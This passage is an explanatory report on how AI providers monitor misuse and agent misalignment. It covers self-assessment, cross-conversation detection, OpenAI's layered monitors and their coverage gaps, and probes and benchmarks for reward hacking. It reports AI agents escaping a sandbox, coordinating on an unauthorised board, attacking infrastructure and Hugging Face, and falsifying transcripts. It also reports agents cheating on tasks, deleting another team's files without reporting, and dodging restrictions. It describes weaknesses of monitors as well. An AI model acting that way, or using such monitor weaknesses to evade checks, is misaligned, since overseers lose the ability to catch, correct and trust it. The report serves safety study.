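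Human review can add days to the response. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a man who told Claude on a Friday afternoon in August that he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. Anthropic notified the police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday and banned the account. The man later told a newspaper that he had been joking, and as of early September he faced no charges. It is unclear how much of the delay came before the alarm. Brinsa points out that Anthropic has published no threshold for going to the police, so users cannot tell what would make an employee pass on their conversation.

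Review after the fact depends on logs, and a configuration mistake can stop the logging. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting, meant only for internal use, that stopped the filters from blocking contractors' conversations. It also turned off logging of what the filters flagged, so they gave no protection on this traffic, however accurate they were.

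Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 scan every message people sent during the affected period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. Of the other 440, 378 came from red-teaming (deliberate attempts to test the safeguards) and 62 did not. Staff read all 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is reassuring about the flagged transcripts, but it is little evidence about anything the scan missed. The scan was possible only because Anthropic still had the raw transcripts.

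### Self-assessment

In October 2026 Anthropic published a much cheaper way to review conversations. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe how Claude itself gives a preliminary safety assessment right after it responds. Software appends a short instruction to the conversation, something like "Please reflect on the safety of this conversation". Claude then returns:

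- whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, such as one that may break Anthropic's usage policy;
- the kind of harm;
- a priority score for human review;
- whether Claude refused;
- one sentence explaining the assessment.

Users don't see any of this, 凤凰网 reports, and it does not become part of the conversation that Claude reads on the next turn.

The method takes little compute because it reuses intermediate results from generating the response. To produce a new token, a language model needs results called keys and values for all the earlier tokens. Software stores them in a *KV cache* so that the model doesn't have to compute them again. When Claude finishes a response, the cache covers the whole conversation, so the model only has to process the appended instruction and write a few more tokens. A separate classifier starts with an empty cache and has to process the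 whole conversation itself.

In a conversation of 20 exchanges with 1,000 tokens each, a separate classifier that rereads the transcript after every exchange processes 1,000 tokens, then 2,000, and so on up to 20,000, for a total of 210,000. If each self-assessment takes 60 tokens, all 20 take 1,200. The actual difference in computation is smaller than the difference in token counts, since a large model uses more computation per token than a small classifier, and the classifier could also use a cache. Still, 凤凰网 reports that the extra computation on production traffic is less than 2%.

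Claude needed training to do this well. A stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, used the full safety rules to write example assessments, and Claude learned to produce similar ones. Anthropic trained it only on the text of the assessments, not on the users' requests or Claude's replies, so that it would not pick up bad behaviour from them. A second stage, reinforcement learning, rewarded assessments for the right format, the correct verdict, categories and refusal label, and a priority score close to the stronger model's.

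On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The 78% measures agreement with another AI classifier, not detection of verified harm, so the true share of harmful conversations that self-assessment catches could be quite far from it.

Suppose 1,000 conversations are truly harmful. The stronger classifier flags 800 of them, along with 200 harmless ones. Self-assessment flags 780 of the 1,000 conversations that the classifier flagged. If those 780 include all 200 harmless conversations, and self-assessment catches none of the 200 harmful ones that the classifier missed, it has found 580 harmful conversations. If all 780 are harmful, and self-assessment also catches the 200 that the classifier missed, it has found 980. Its true recall could be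 anywhere from 58% to 98%.

The false-positive rate has a similar weakness. If the test treats the stronger classifier's verdicts as correct, it counts a harmful conversation that only self-assessment detects as a false alarm. Both models may also miss some harm. Self-assessment learned from a stronger model, and 凤凰网 lists that model's blind spots among its limitations. If the classifier used in the test has the same blind spots, comparing results against it will not reveal them.

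How well self-assessment works depends heavily on the model. In a test of four model sizes, the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%, again at a 1% false-positive rate. The 96% is well above Fable 5's 78%, so the two tests presumably used different conversations or different measures. But the trend suggests that self-assessment is a poor safeguard for a provider's smallest and cheapest models.

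It also seems to recognise kinds of misuse it was not trained on. When Anthropic removed all examples of either cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, recall in the missing category hardly fell, and for fraud it stayed above 80%. A conventional probe recognises only the categories its developers labelled in advance.

O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that the method relies on a model's report on itself. If a user has manipulated Claude into helping with something harmful, the same manipulated model judges the conversation. A small external classifier understands less, but it may be unaffected by whatever persuaded the main model.

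This objection applies mainly to conversations in which Claude complied, but the 78% also includes those in which it refused. If half of the harmful conversations ended in refusals and self-assessment caught 98% of those, it would have caught only 58% of the rest, which are the dangerous ones. Anthropic could calculate the two rates separately because each assessment records whether Claude refused.

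Some evidence suggests that determined attackers are harder to catch. When researchers tested self-assessment as a real-time block, it reduced attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, according to 凤凰网. Attackers can also tell from a block that the monitor has detected them. Anthropic therefore uses self-assessment offline to flag conversations without interrupting them, and Zhang, Xia and colleagues present it as "an additional layer" beside other classifiers. O'Shei similarly recommends combining self-checks with fixed controls that a model's arguments can't override.

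The method has been useful as an extra layer. Zhang, Xia and colleagues report that since June it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. 凤凰网 describes one customer whose traffic contained more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In September the method helped expose a group that was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to automate romance and investment scams. These cases come from live traffic, so they are better evidence of usefulness than a laboratory score, but they don't show what share of such misuse the method catches.

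Self-assessment also allows narrow exceptions. If an administrator notes that a customer is legitimately looking for flaws in a particular open-source program, Claude stops flagging work on that program but still flags attacks on other targets. This is much safer than switching off protection for a whole group of users, as happened with the contractors. Misbehaviour that a model starts on its own initiative is harder to catch. Self-assessment has recorded agents taking actions that users had not authorised, but a model capable of deceiving its user could also lie in its assessment.

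### Misuse spread over many conversations

Some misuse can't be detected from a single conversation. One request for a friendly comment about a restaurant is harmless, but 10,000 of them from related accounts probably come from a click farm. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a more serious case, an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which one AI agent delegated attack tasks to others and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. A monitor that scores each request separately may classify the requests in such an operation as routine technical work.

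Giving the monitor the whole transcript helps with the part of the problem that lies within one conversation. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) includes one monitor that receives a single message and others that receive the conversation so far. One of its prompts has the monitor judge the assistant's latest action rather than the content of the requests, which matters when an agent does something harmful without being asked.

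To find misuse that spans separate conversations, a provider has to analyse them together. In what Anthropic calls hierarchical summarisation, a model summarises individual interactions and then summarises the summaries, which reveals patterns such as click farms. The model's instructions list known harms, but it must also flag obviously harmful use that isn't on the list. An older tool, Clio, extracts features from each conversation, such as the topic and the number of turns, and groups similar conversations. Axios' *Anthropic's new weapon to detect abuse* (2024) reported that Clio could detect new threat actors and that Anthropic had used it to monitor queries about elections.

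A simpler approach is to count flags. Each night, according to 凤凰网, Anthropic's system groups the day's self-assessment flags by organisation, and customers with several high-priority flags go to the security team. At a false-positive rate of 1%, an innocent customer with 100 conversations a day would receive about one flag a day. If false flags were independent, its chance of receiving ten or more that day would be less than one in ten million. A customer that misuses the model in 20 of its 100 conversations would receive about 16 flags, assuming a true recall of 78%. A monitor that is far too noisy to judge individual conversations can therefore be quite good at identifying customers who repeatedly misuse the model.

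In practice, false flags aren't independent. A poison control centre or a security company could set off the monitor many times a day for legitimate reasons. The system also has to allow for a customer's size, since a customer with 100,000 daily conversations would receive about 1,000 false flags by chance. Counting flags also fails when every request looks innocent, because none is flagged. Only analysis of the content across conversations can help in that case.

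Both methods are slow compared with the attacks they are meant to detect. If the grouping runs once a night, an average of 12 hours passes after a flag before anyone sees the pattern. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes an intruder who went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Nightly analysis is better suited to campaigns that last for weeks.

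### Customers whose data the provider does not keep

Looking for patterns across conversations requires storing them, which many banks, hospitals and law firms don't want a provider to do. They often buy access under zero data retention. Under this arrangement, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, the provider analyses prompts and responses and then discards them. Automated checks can still screen each request, but the provider has no history to search for patterns.

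Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that sophisticated misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts, so a monitor must be able to compare them over time. Anthropic first addressed this with a 30-day retention policy for its most capable models, which it applied from 9 June 2026 to organisations that had previously had zero retention. Consumer accounts were unaffected because the company already stored their conversations. Customers generally understood the reason for the policy, but many in regulated industries found it hard to use a model under those terms.

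In August, Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that OpenAI was testing "Private Safety Processing" with early customers. The system looks for misuse across related interactions under zero retention and sends OpenAI only a narrowly defined safety signal.

Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in September and opened a public beta in November. The customer can store its conversations in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys and access rules. Automated systems scan a rolling window of these conversations for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, or the use of stolen credentials. When they detect a pattern, they create a "Safety Case", which the customer's security team can retrieve from storage or feed into its existing security software.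 The case contains no prompts or responses, so an investigator has to look up the conversations in the customer's records.

Anthropic's staff cannot read the conversations, and the company does not use them to train models or classifiers. The service is free, but customers pay their cloud provider for storage and, as Help Net Security points out, need their own staff to handle the alerts. Handling alerts in-house may be an improvement for a large bank, because its investigators know what different employees should be doing and have clearance to read confidential material.

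The arrangement works best when the customer is the victim, for example when a criminal has stolen its access key or its agent has gone beyond its instructions. It is less convincing when the customer is responsible for the misuse, because the warning goes to the people doing it. Anthropic may also find it harder to improve its monitors. It acknowledges that human reviewers help confirm real misuse and clear false positives, but here those reviewers work for the customer, and Anthropic learns from their verdicts only if the customer shares them. The announcement includes no recall or false-positive rate for the new monitors.

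Until the new system was ready, eligible customers received zero retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Pogorelec describes the older safeguards for these customers as screening requests individually, which would have made misuse spread across several requests harder to detect.

### What a provider's threat report shows

Anthropic's September threat report shows that the company finds serious misuse. It covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. In one case, a group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine. In another, criminals extracted data belonging to about 200 customers of one software company.

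Anthropic says that these are its most notable cases, not typical ones. Its *Threat Intelligence* page lists detection tools, the enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources as ways cases are found, so a monitor did not necessarily catch every operation in the report. Anthropic also used both automated safeguards and human investigations to identify the 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026.

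All but one of the misuse cases in the September report involved Anthropic's less powerful Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The exception was an illicit attempt at distillation, or training one model on another's outputs. The pattern may mean that the stronger safeguards on the Fable and Mythos models work, but those models were also available for less of the period. The size test suggests that self-assessment works poorly on small models, so it may be weakest on the models most of these attackers used.

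Some of the operations that Anthropic describes as "disrupted" had already done damage. The espionage group had taken more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. In another case, an attacker used a stolen AI access key for roughly three weeks to attack further organisations. Anthropic tries to measure how much more harm attackers did with AI than they could have done without it. But to know how much harm its bans prevented, it would also have to estimate what the attackers would have done next, including whether they would have switched to another company's model.

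The report gives many examples of misuse that Anthropic found but does not count the operations it missed. A provider could estimate that number by comparing independent sources. For example, if its monitors found 80 operations in a year, outside partners found 20, and 10 were on both lists, then the monitors found half of the partners' cases. They probably also found about half of all cases, which suggests a total of 160. The two lists together contain 90, leaving about 70 that nobody found. The true number would probably be higher, because both sources are more likely to find conspicuous operations and may both miss careful ones.

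## Monitoring AI agents inside the companies that build them

AI companies use their own models heavily. At OpenAI and Anthropic, agents write code, run experiments and work on research computers, often with the access rights of the employee who started them. Some run on models that are never released to the public. An agent with this access can do damage even without a malicious user. For example, if it lacks a permission it needs for its task, it may look for a way around the restriction. Developers call it *misalignment* when a model acts against its makers' intentions, and they monitor their agents for signs of it.

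Asking the agent to assess itself, as Anthropic does with Claude to find misuse, is a weak check here because the agent's own behavior is in question. Developers mostly use a separate model that reads the agent's *trajectory*, the full record of one task, including what the agent saw, the commands it ran and usually its chain of thought, the text a model writes while working out what to do. If an agent deletes a failing test, the command alone could be routine cleanup, but a note in the chain of thought that the deletion will hide the failure from the user is hard to misread. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors that read the chain of thought do better than monitors that see only actions, and that longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor.

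### One case in OpenAI's system

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes four automated layers backed by human responders. Suppose an employee asks an agent to repair a program that fails every night. The agent can't open a file it needs, finds a colleague's password in an old log, and uses it to log in to the machine that holds the file.

Activation probes check the case first, because they cost the least. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) explains one way to build such a probe. Reward hacking means getting a good score through a shortcut, such as copying the answer key, without doing the task. Goodfire, which sells tools for reading models' internal states, averaged those states over simple examples with cheating and over examples without it, and subtracted one average from the other:

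d = average state when cheating − average state when not cheating.

The numbers in d are the weights of a linear probe. If the averages were (3, 1) and (1, 2), d would be (2, −1). A new state of (4, 1) would score 7, which suggests cheating, and a state of (1, 3) would score −1.

Goodfire reports that its probes caught reward hacking that monitors reading the chain of thought missed. It also found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs across three leading open models and three common benchmarks. At that rate, no company could have people review every detection, so companies need a way to separate minor cheating from serious incidents such as password theft.

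In OpenAI's system, a language model called the model-based reviewer judges the case first. For the stolen password, it would have to work out whether the password belonged to someone else and whether anyone had allowed the agent to use it. If the case still looks suspicious, an investigative agent can follow up such questions over several steps. The next layer, automated investigation, brings in further logs, which might show whether the login succeeded and what the agent copied. Finally, human responders can change the password and stop the agent, or find out that the colleague had given permission.

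The probes will wrongly clear some harmful cases, so OpenAI also passes on a random 5% of everything they clear. This rarely rescues an individual case. If the probes catch 90% of harmful cases, the sample raises the share that reaches the reviewer to only 90.5%. It works much better against a blind spot. If the probes wrongly clear the same kind of behaviour 50 times, the chance that the reviewer gets at least one of those cases is

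1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%.

The sample also lets OpenAI estimate how much the probes miss, but it adds a lot of work. If agents complete a million tasks a day and the probes flag 1% of them, the reviewer receives 10,000 flagged cases and 49,500 random ones.

### Tests on recorded incidents

OpenAI tested the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and also audits current internal traffic. The system rated 79.6% of the recorded incidents as urgent. It flagged 90.3% for at least an ordinary security review and 91.4% for at least a misalignment review, and did not flag the other 8.6% at any of these levels.

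These percentages would all fit a set of 93 incidents, with 74 rated urgent and eight unflagged. If the set is that size, the true rate of urgent ratings could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 87%. How the incidents were chosen probably matters more than how many there were. People can only record incidents they notice, so the set is likely to contain few subtle ones.

The gap between 79.6% and 91.4% affects response time. If staff took up urgent cases after an hour and all others after a day, 74 of the 85 flagged incidents would wait one hour and 11 would wait 24 hours. Those 11 would make up 13% of the flagged incidents but 78% of the total waiting time. If a password had been stolen, a day's delay could be as harmful as having no alarm.

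The results depended heavily on the model doing the monitoring. With two weaker models, the share of incidents rated urgent was 20.4% and 63.4%. But OpenAI had tuned the instructions for the strongest model, and a weaker model might do better with instructions written for it, so the instructions probably explain only part of the gap. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) found the same trend in ordinary chatbot conversations, rather than in agents at work. OpenAI's models looked for misbehaviour in the conversations and rated its severity from 0 to 7. GPT-5's ratings matched human experts' more closely than the older o3's did, and o3's matched them more closely than the still older o1's. The stronger models also found more of the real problems without raising more false alarms.

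A developer's strongest monitor is often the same model as the agent, or a close relative of it. If the model has learned to deceive its makers, a copy monitoring it may hide its misbehavior. *How our new Control Red Team is stress-testing frontier monitors*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists this among the unsolved problems and adds that researchers have no way yet to establish that a monitor can be trusted. An older model may be safer in this respect, but OpenAI's test suggests that it would rate far fewer incidents as urgent.

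Running both helps if they make different mistakes. The strongest model failed to rate 20.4% of incidents as urgent, and the better of the two weaker ones failed on 36.6%. If those failures were independent, both would fail on only

0.204 × 0.366 = 7.5%.

Adding a weaker model to a stronger one gains nothing if the weaker model fails on every incident that the stronger one gets wrong. An OpenAI researcher said in March 2026 that the company already checked each trajectory several times with different monitors, including older models. The researcher thought the strongest models should do most of the monitoring for now, because the main problem in practice was agents focused excessively on completing their task, or appearing to, rather than agents with secret plans of their own.

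### The Hugging Face incident

A monitor cannot detect activity that never reaches it. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI ran the tests in an isolated environment, or sandbox, and disabled certain safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' true abilities. The agents got out of the sandbox, attacked OpenAI's own research infrastructure and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Much of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI used only internally, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

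METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident and published its findings in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Goodfire describes the break-in, which was not aimed at money or secrets, as reconnaissance by agents trying to learn how to get away with cheating on their test.

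OpenAI's monitoring was not running on this evaluation, so it caught nothing, regardless of its recall. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists safeguard coverage in internal evaluations among the things that went wrong, along with reward hacking and difficult tasks that gave the agents no safe way to stop.

Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, reports that the physicist Barak Shoshany said the incident had "disproven" containment and monitoring. Henry objects that monitoring could not have failed because nobody had tried it on these agents. Henry is right about the monitor. Shoshany's conclusion is more convincing as a criticism of the company, which had built a monitor but left it off during a hacking test, a safety problem that better software would not have solved.

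### What the replay can prove

In its August report, OpenAI wrote that the monitor it was then using would have alerted the security team "more than a day" before the agents reached Hugging Face. In October, it reported that it had replayed the incident's records through its improved system, which raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and over 30 hours before the outside breach.

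This is good evidence that a monitor could have picked out the warning signs in the records early. Even if OpenAI had needed a full day after the alarm to shut the agents down, it would have finished before the breach at Hugging Face. The replay is weaker evidence that a monitor could have prevented the damage inside OpenAI, because the agents could do harm there as soon as they were out.

Events in the earlier months give reason to doubt that anyone would have used those 30 hours. According to OpenAI's report, the agents' unexpected communication through an internal store for software packages dates to May. In early July they compromised the store and caused an outage. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, notes that an OpenAI team saw agents using a message board in late May and on other occasions, and decided not to interfere, halt the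 work or tell anyone more senior. In Mowshowitz's account, OpenAI dealt with the situation only after agents attacked its own systems on 19 July. The company had a warning weeks before the breach and did not act on it. An automated alarm might have got a better response, especially if it was marked urgent, but a replay cannot test that. Pausing agents automatically would reduce the dependence on human judgement.

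Like other replay tests, this one benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI improved the system after the incident. An alarm at the right moment also doesn't show how many other alarms the team would have received that day.

Henry also reports that the agents believed a scorer would read their transcripts, and that METR found falsified passages in about 7% of those it evaluated. The changes it found were all small, so they probably made little difference to the replay, but METR could not rule out having missed more skilful falsifications. Agents that knew a security monitor was reading might also have behaved differently from the start, in ways a replay can't show.

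Reconstructing events without a monitor is slow and expensive. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and a message board of about 1.2 million file fragments. The METR team spent roughly $400,000 on AI agents to do much of the reading, and had to ask OpenAI to raise its limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. The team was not sure it could trust what the agents reported. This is some of the best evidence for continuous monitoring, because the same reading has to happen either way and is more useful before the break-in.

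### What "more than 99.9%" counted

In March, four months before the incident, OpenAI reported that it monitored more than 99.9% of its internal traffic from coding agents that employees used for their work. The unmonitored traffic came mainly from bespoke or local setups. The hacking evaluation was not part of the traffic OpenAI was measuring, so the failure in July does not contradict the March figure.

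A coverage figure is informative only if the reader knows which tasks it is a percentage of. For example, a company's agents might complete 10 million coding tasks and another 4 million tasks in training and evaluation. If the company monitors 99.9% of the first group and none of the second, it can correctly report 99.9% coverage of coding while monitoring only 71% of all tasks. The unmonitored tasks may also be riskier, since some involve new models with safeguards switched off.

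Within its limits, the March system seems to have worked reasonably well. GPT-5.4 Thinking, then OpenAI's strongest model, read the whole trajectory, including the chain of thought, and more serious cases went to human reviewers within 30 minutes. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the system had monitored tens of millions of coding trajectories in five months. No real conversation triggered the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for problems such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 conversations triggered a moderate alert, many of them from OpenAI's own staff testing the system. That is roughly seven a day, which a small team can handle.

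The monitor also flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, along with other incidents they had not. Catching what employees reported is a fairly easy test, because they report what they happen to notice, and a monitor that passes may still miss subtle incidents.

The monitoring mostly found agents that too readily tried to get around restrictions to finish a task, including some that tried to upload files to the public internet. One case was harder to interpret. After an automated process had asked a model for the time hundreds of times, the model began replying with text that looked like an attempt to trick its user into running harmful commands. OpenAI attributed this to extreme confusion, while some readers thought the model was trying to make the questions stop. A monitor can reliably flag such behaviour without identifying its cause, but the right fix depends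 on the cause.

Outside evaluators later estimated coverage themselves. Constantin (2026), in *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system*, reports that 75% to 94% of the agentic traffic from OpenAI's strongest models was eligible for monitoring, as was 99.2% of internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. No reinforcement learning training runs were covered when the evaluators arrived in July.

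"Eligible" is a weaker word than "monitored". METR estimated that a fault had left about 10% of eligible Codex traffic unwatched from May to July. Staff had noticed the fault before the evaluators came, and fixed it during their visit. Taking both figures together, the monitor covered about

0.992 × 0.90 = 89%

of internal Codex traffic in those months. That is still high, but it means that roughly one part in nine went unwatched, where the March figure implied fewer than one in a thousand. The fault may have appeared after March, and the two estimates may not count traffic in the same way. Either way, coverage changes as engineers change the software, so a company has to keep measuring it.

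The coverage estimates came from a broader stress test, described in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026). Two outside researchers spent three weeks examining the system as it stood in July and found several new weaknesses. OpenAI says it has since fixed those that affected its production safeguards.

OpenAI has also extended its monitoring, which by late October covered training, evaluations, internal use and selected external deployments, according to webindia123's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* (2026). The wider coverage addresses the gap behind the July incident more directly than better recall could. In December, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discussed monitoring in training and monitoring of internal use separately, and listed both with fixed tests and adversarial audits as ways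 to measure how a model behaves.

### Anthropic's internal monitoring

Anthropic relies on a wider mix of channels. Its February 2026 risk report lists automatic monitoring of employees' use of Claude Code, which takes place offline, after the agent has acted. The report also lists monitoring of pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase), ordinary security monitoring, reports from outside users, safety research on the models, and informal monitoring, in which employees notice odd behaviour in the course of their work.

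Several of these channels do not depend on reading the agent's reasoning. A check on pull requests, for example, examines the code an agent proposes to add, regardless of what the agent wrote about it. It can catch a bad change that the Claude Code monitor let through, but not an agent that does damage without proposing a change. Informal monitoring is the least dependable, as OpenAI's experience in May suggests, because employees have to recognise a warning sign and tell someone who can act.

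Anthropic also has a faster internal monitor, which reviews each of a coding agent's actions before it takes effect. AISI has tested successive versions of it. This kind of monitor can block the harmful actions it recognises before they do any harm, but it slows the agent down. If an agent takes 200 actions and each check lasts two seconds, the task takes nearly seven minutes longer. The monitor also has to assess each action without information about what follows, whereas an offline monitor can use the record of the whole task. A company with both can block the obvious cases immediately and look for the rest afterwards.

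Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic can measure recall on real misaligned agents, because confirmed cases are rare. Both therefore evaluate their offline monitors with synthetic attacks, transcripts that researchers construct to contain the kind of harmful action a misaligned model might take. This gives as many test cases as anyone cares to write, with known answers. But the result depends on what the researchers thought of. If a monitor catches 95% of the kinds of attack they imagined and 40% of the others, and the others make up a fifth of real attacks, its true recall is

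0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 84%,

and the synthetic test would still give 95%.

Anthropic's next risk report, dated 14 August 2026, covered the period to 15 July. The Next Web reports that the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". This estimate covers the models and all the safeguards around them, so it does not show how good the monitoring is. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the document because it disclosed alarming things that Anthropic could have kept to itself, though this view assumes that the company did not leave out the worst.

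### How well anyone understands these monitors

AISI found weaknesses in every version of Anthropic's monitor that it tested, and several in a Google DeepMind monitor that reviews agents' reasoning after they act. Its results helped Anthropic improve successive versions and informed the company's testing of Claude Mythos Preview. Such tests are clearly useful for finding faults, but AISI is much less confident about using those faults to estimate the probability that a harmful action would go undetected, which it describes as an area with many open problems.

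One difficulty in testing a monitor is deciding how capable the simulated attacker should be. A tester who can try an attack thousands of times and see the monitor's score after each attempt has an advantage a real agent would lack, so the results may be too pessimistic. The results are too optimistic if the tester is less capable than the agent. AISI thinks agents may soon outperform human experts at such attacks, and warns that a monitor that stops AISI's own team might then still fail against a misaligned agent.

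Monitors that read the chain of thought depend on the text reflecting what the model is really doing. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that leading models are generally, but not perfectly, monitorable in this sense. One way to test this is to give a model an innocent main task and a secret harmful one, and check whether a monitor can tell from the chain of thought that the model completed the harmful one. But researchers first have to establish whether it did. They often use rules of thumb for this, which produce wrong labels and therefore wrong scores for the monitor. Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability is still an open problem.

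Probes offer a partial alternative, since they don't depend on what the model writes. Henry describes an experiment in which Anthropic put Claude Sonnet 4.5 through 100 scenarios designed to elicit misbehaviour. It misbehaved in none of them, but in over 80% its output included a suspicion that it was being tested. When the researchers suppressed the internal signals that seemed to carry this suspicion, the misbehaviour rate rose to as much as 8% or 9% with some signals, and stayed between 0% and 5% with most. Suppressing random signals had no such effect. The model's internal states therefore held information that was missing from its perfect score. Anthropic did not conclude that the model was scheming, and even the highest rate was below the previous model's 11%.

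Henry also warns that the pattern a probe relies on may not hold when the task changes, as happened in 2021 with a pattern researchers had found in an older language model. Such a failure would matter a good deal in a system like OpenAI's, where the probes determine what reaches most of the later layers. For *Loss of Oversight*, a report for AISI, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) interviewed experts about other ways AI systems could become harder to audit, monitor and investigate.

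## Keeping a risk assessment up to date automatically

A risk assessment is a judgement about how likely harm is and how bad it would be, and it can change even when the monitoring system has raised no alarm. Suppose a company estimates a 2% chance that one of its agents will attempt something seriously damaging this year, and expects its monitor to catch 90% of such attempts. The chance of an attempt that gets through is then 0.2%. If a new test shows that the monitor catches only 80%, the estimate doubles to 0.4%, even though the agents have done nothing wrong.

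Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is a long written argument that bases its verdict about misalignment on eight claims, for example that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Monitoring results are one input among many. Several of the claims use phrases such as "somewhat likely", so nobody can calculate a new level of risk just by entering a new recall figure. The report was also a month out of date when it was published. Software could shorten that delay by rerunning the tests behind the argument, by tying measurements to decisions in advance, or by calculating the risk.

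### Public trackers

The simplest approach is to run the same tests on every new model and publish the scores. The security startup Gray Swan does this with 17 benchmarks in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which it launched on 1 December 2026. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a benchmark that measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Each model works through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one example, an agent had to free up space in a store of build files that several teams shared. It deleted 9,100 MB that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

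OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The uncertainty range for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the difference between 4% and 8% could be noise. The difference between the two Google models is much too large to be noise, so a company that switches models needs a new assessment even if it stays with the same developer.

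Concordia AI, which works on AI safety in China, has run a similar service for longer. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform began with a report on the third quarter of 2025. The platform covers models from 15 developers and four kinds of risk, according to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*: cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. The second version came out on 19 July 2026, by which time multiple models had crossed a key threshold, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. Ten days later, the nonprofit FAR.AI launched a third tracker. Its announcement, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), reports a hundredfold gap between the safeguards of different leading models.

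The trackers differ in how soon they cover new models. Gray Swan tests each new release, whereas a quarterly report can take up to three months to include one. Neither schedule helps when a company gives an agent new tools or instructions, because that changes the risk without updating the published score.

The scores are most useful for a risk assessment if models that do badly on them later cause more incidents. Gray Swan's tracker is too new for anyone to have compared its scores with later incidents. Concordia's older results would allow such a comparison, but making it would require a record of incidents for each model. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 unverified user reports of misbehaving agents. Raw counts would also mislead. If one model has 60 reports and another has 20, but the first does ten times as much work,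 its rate of reported incidents is less than a third of the second's. Only the developers know how much work each model does.

One reason to expect the scores to be imperfect predictors is that cheating depends on the instructions. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. Explicit rules and a threat of automatic failure cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when told not to. A company whose instructions differ from the tracker's may therefore get quite different behaviour from the same model.

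Teammates also affect whether an agent cheats. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so most of the time after seeing a teammate cheat. The share that cheated was 94% when the teammate's cheat was accepted, and still 34% when an AI reviewer rejected it.

This could make a low score misleading for agents that work in teams. Take a model that cheats in 0.8% of runs when it works alone, and suppose that it copies accepted cheats as readily as Vaid's agents did. Ten such agents share a record of their work. The chance that at least one cheats in the first round is

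1 − 0.992¹⁰ = 7.7%.

If agents see another agent's cheat accepted, 94% of them cheat in the second round, compared with 0.8% otherwise. The average cheating rate in the second round is therefore about 8%, ten times the published score of 0.8%, and with 100 agents it rises to 52%. Astra may be much less suggestible, but testing agents individually can't show whether it is.

### Replaying real conversations

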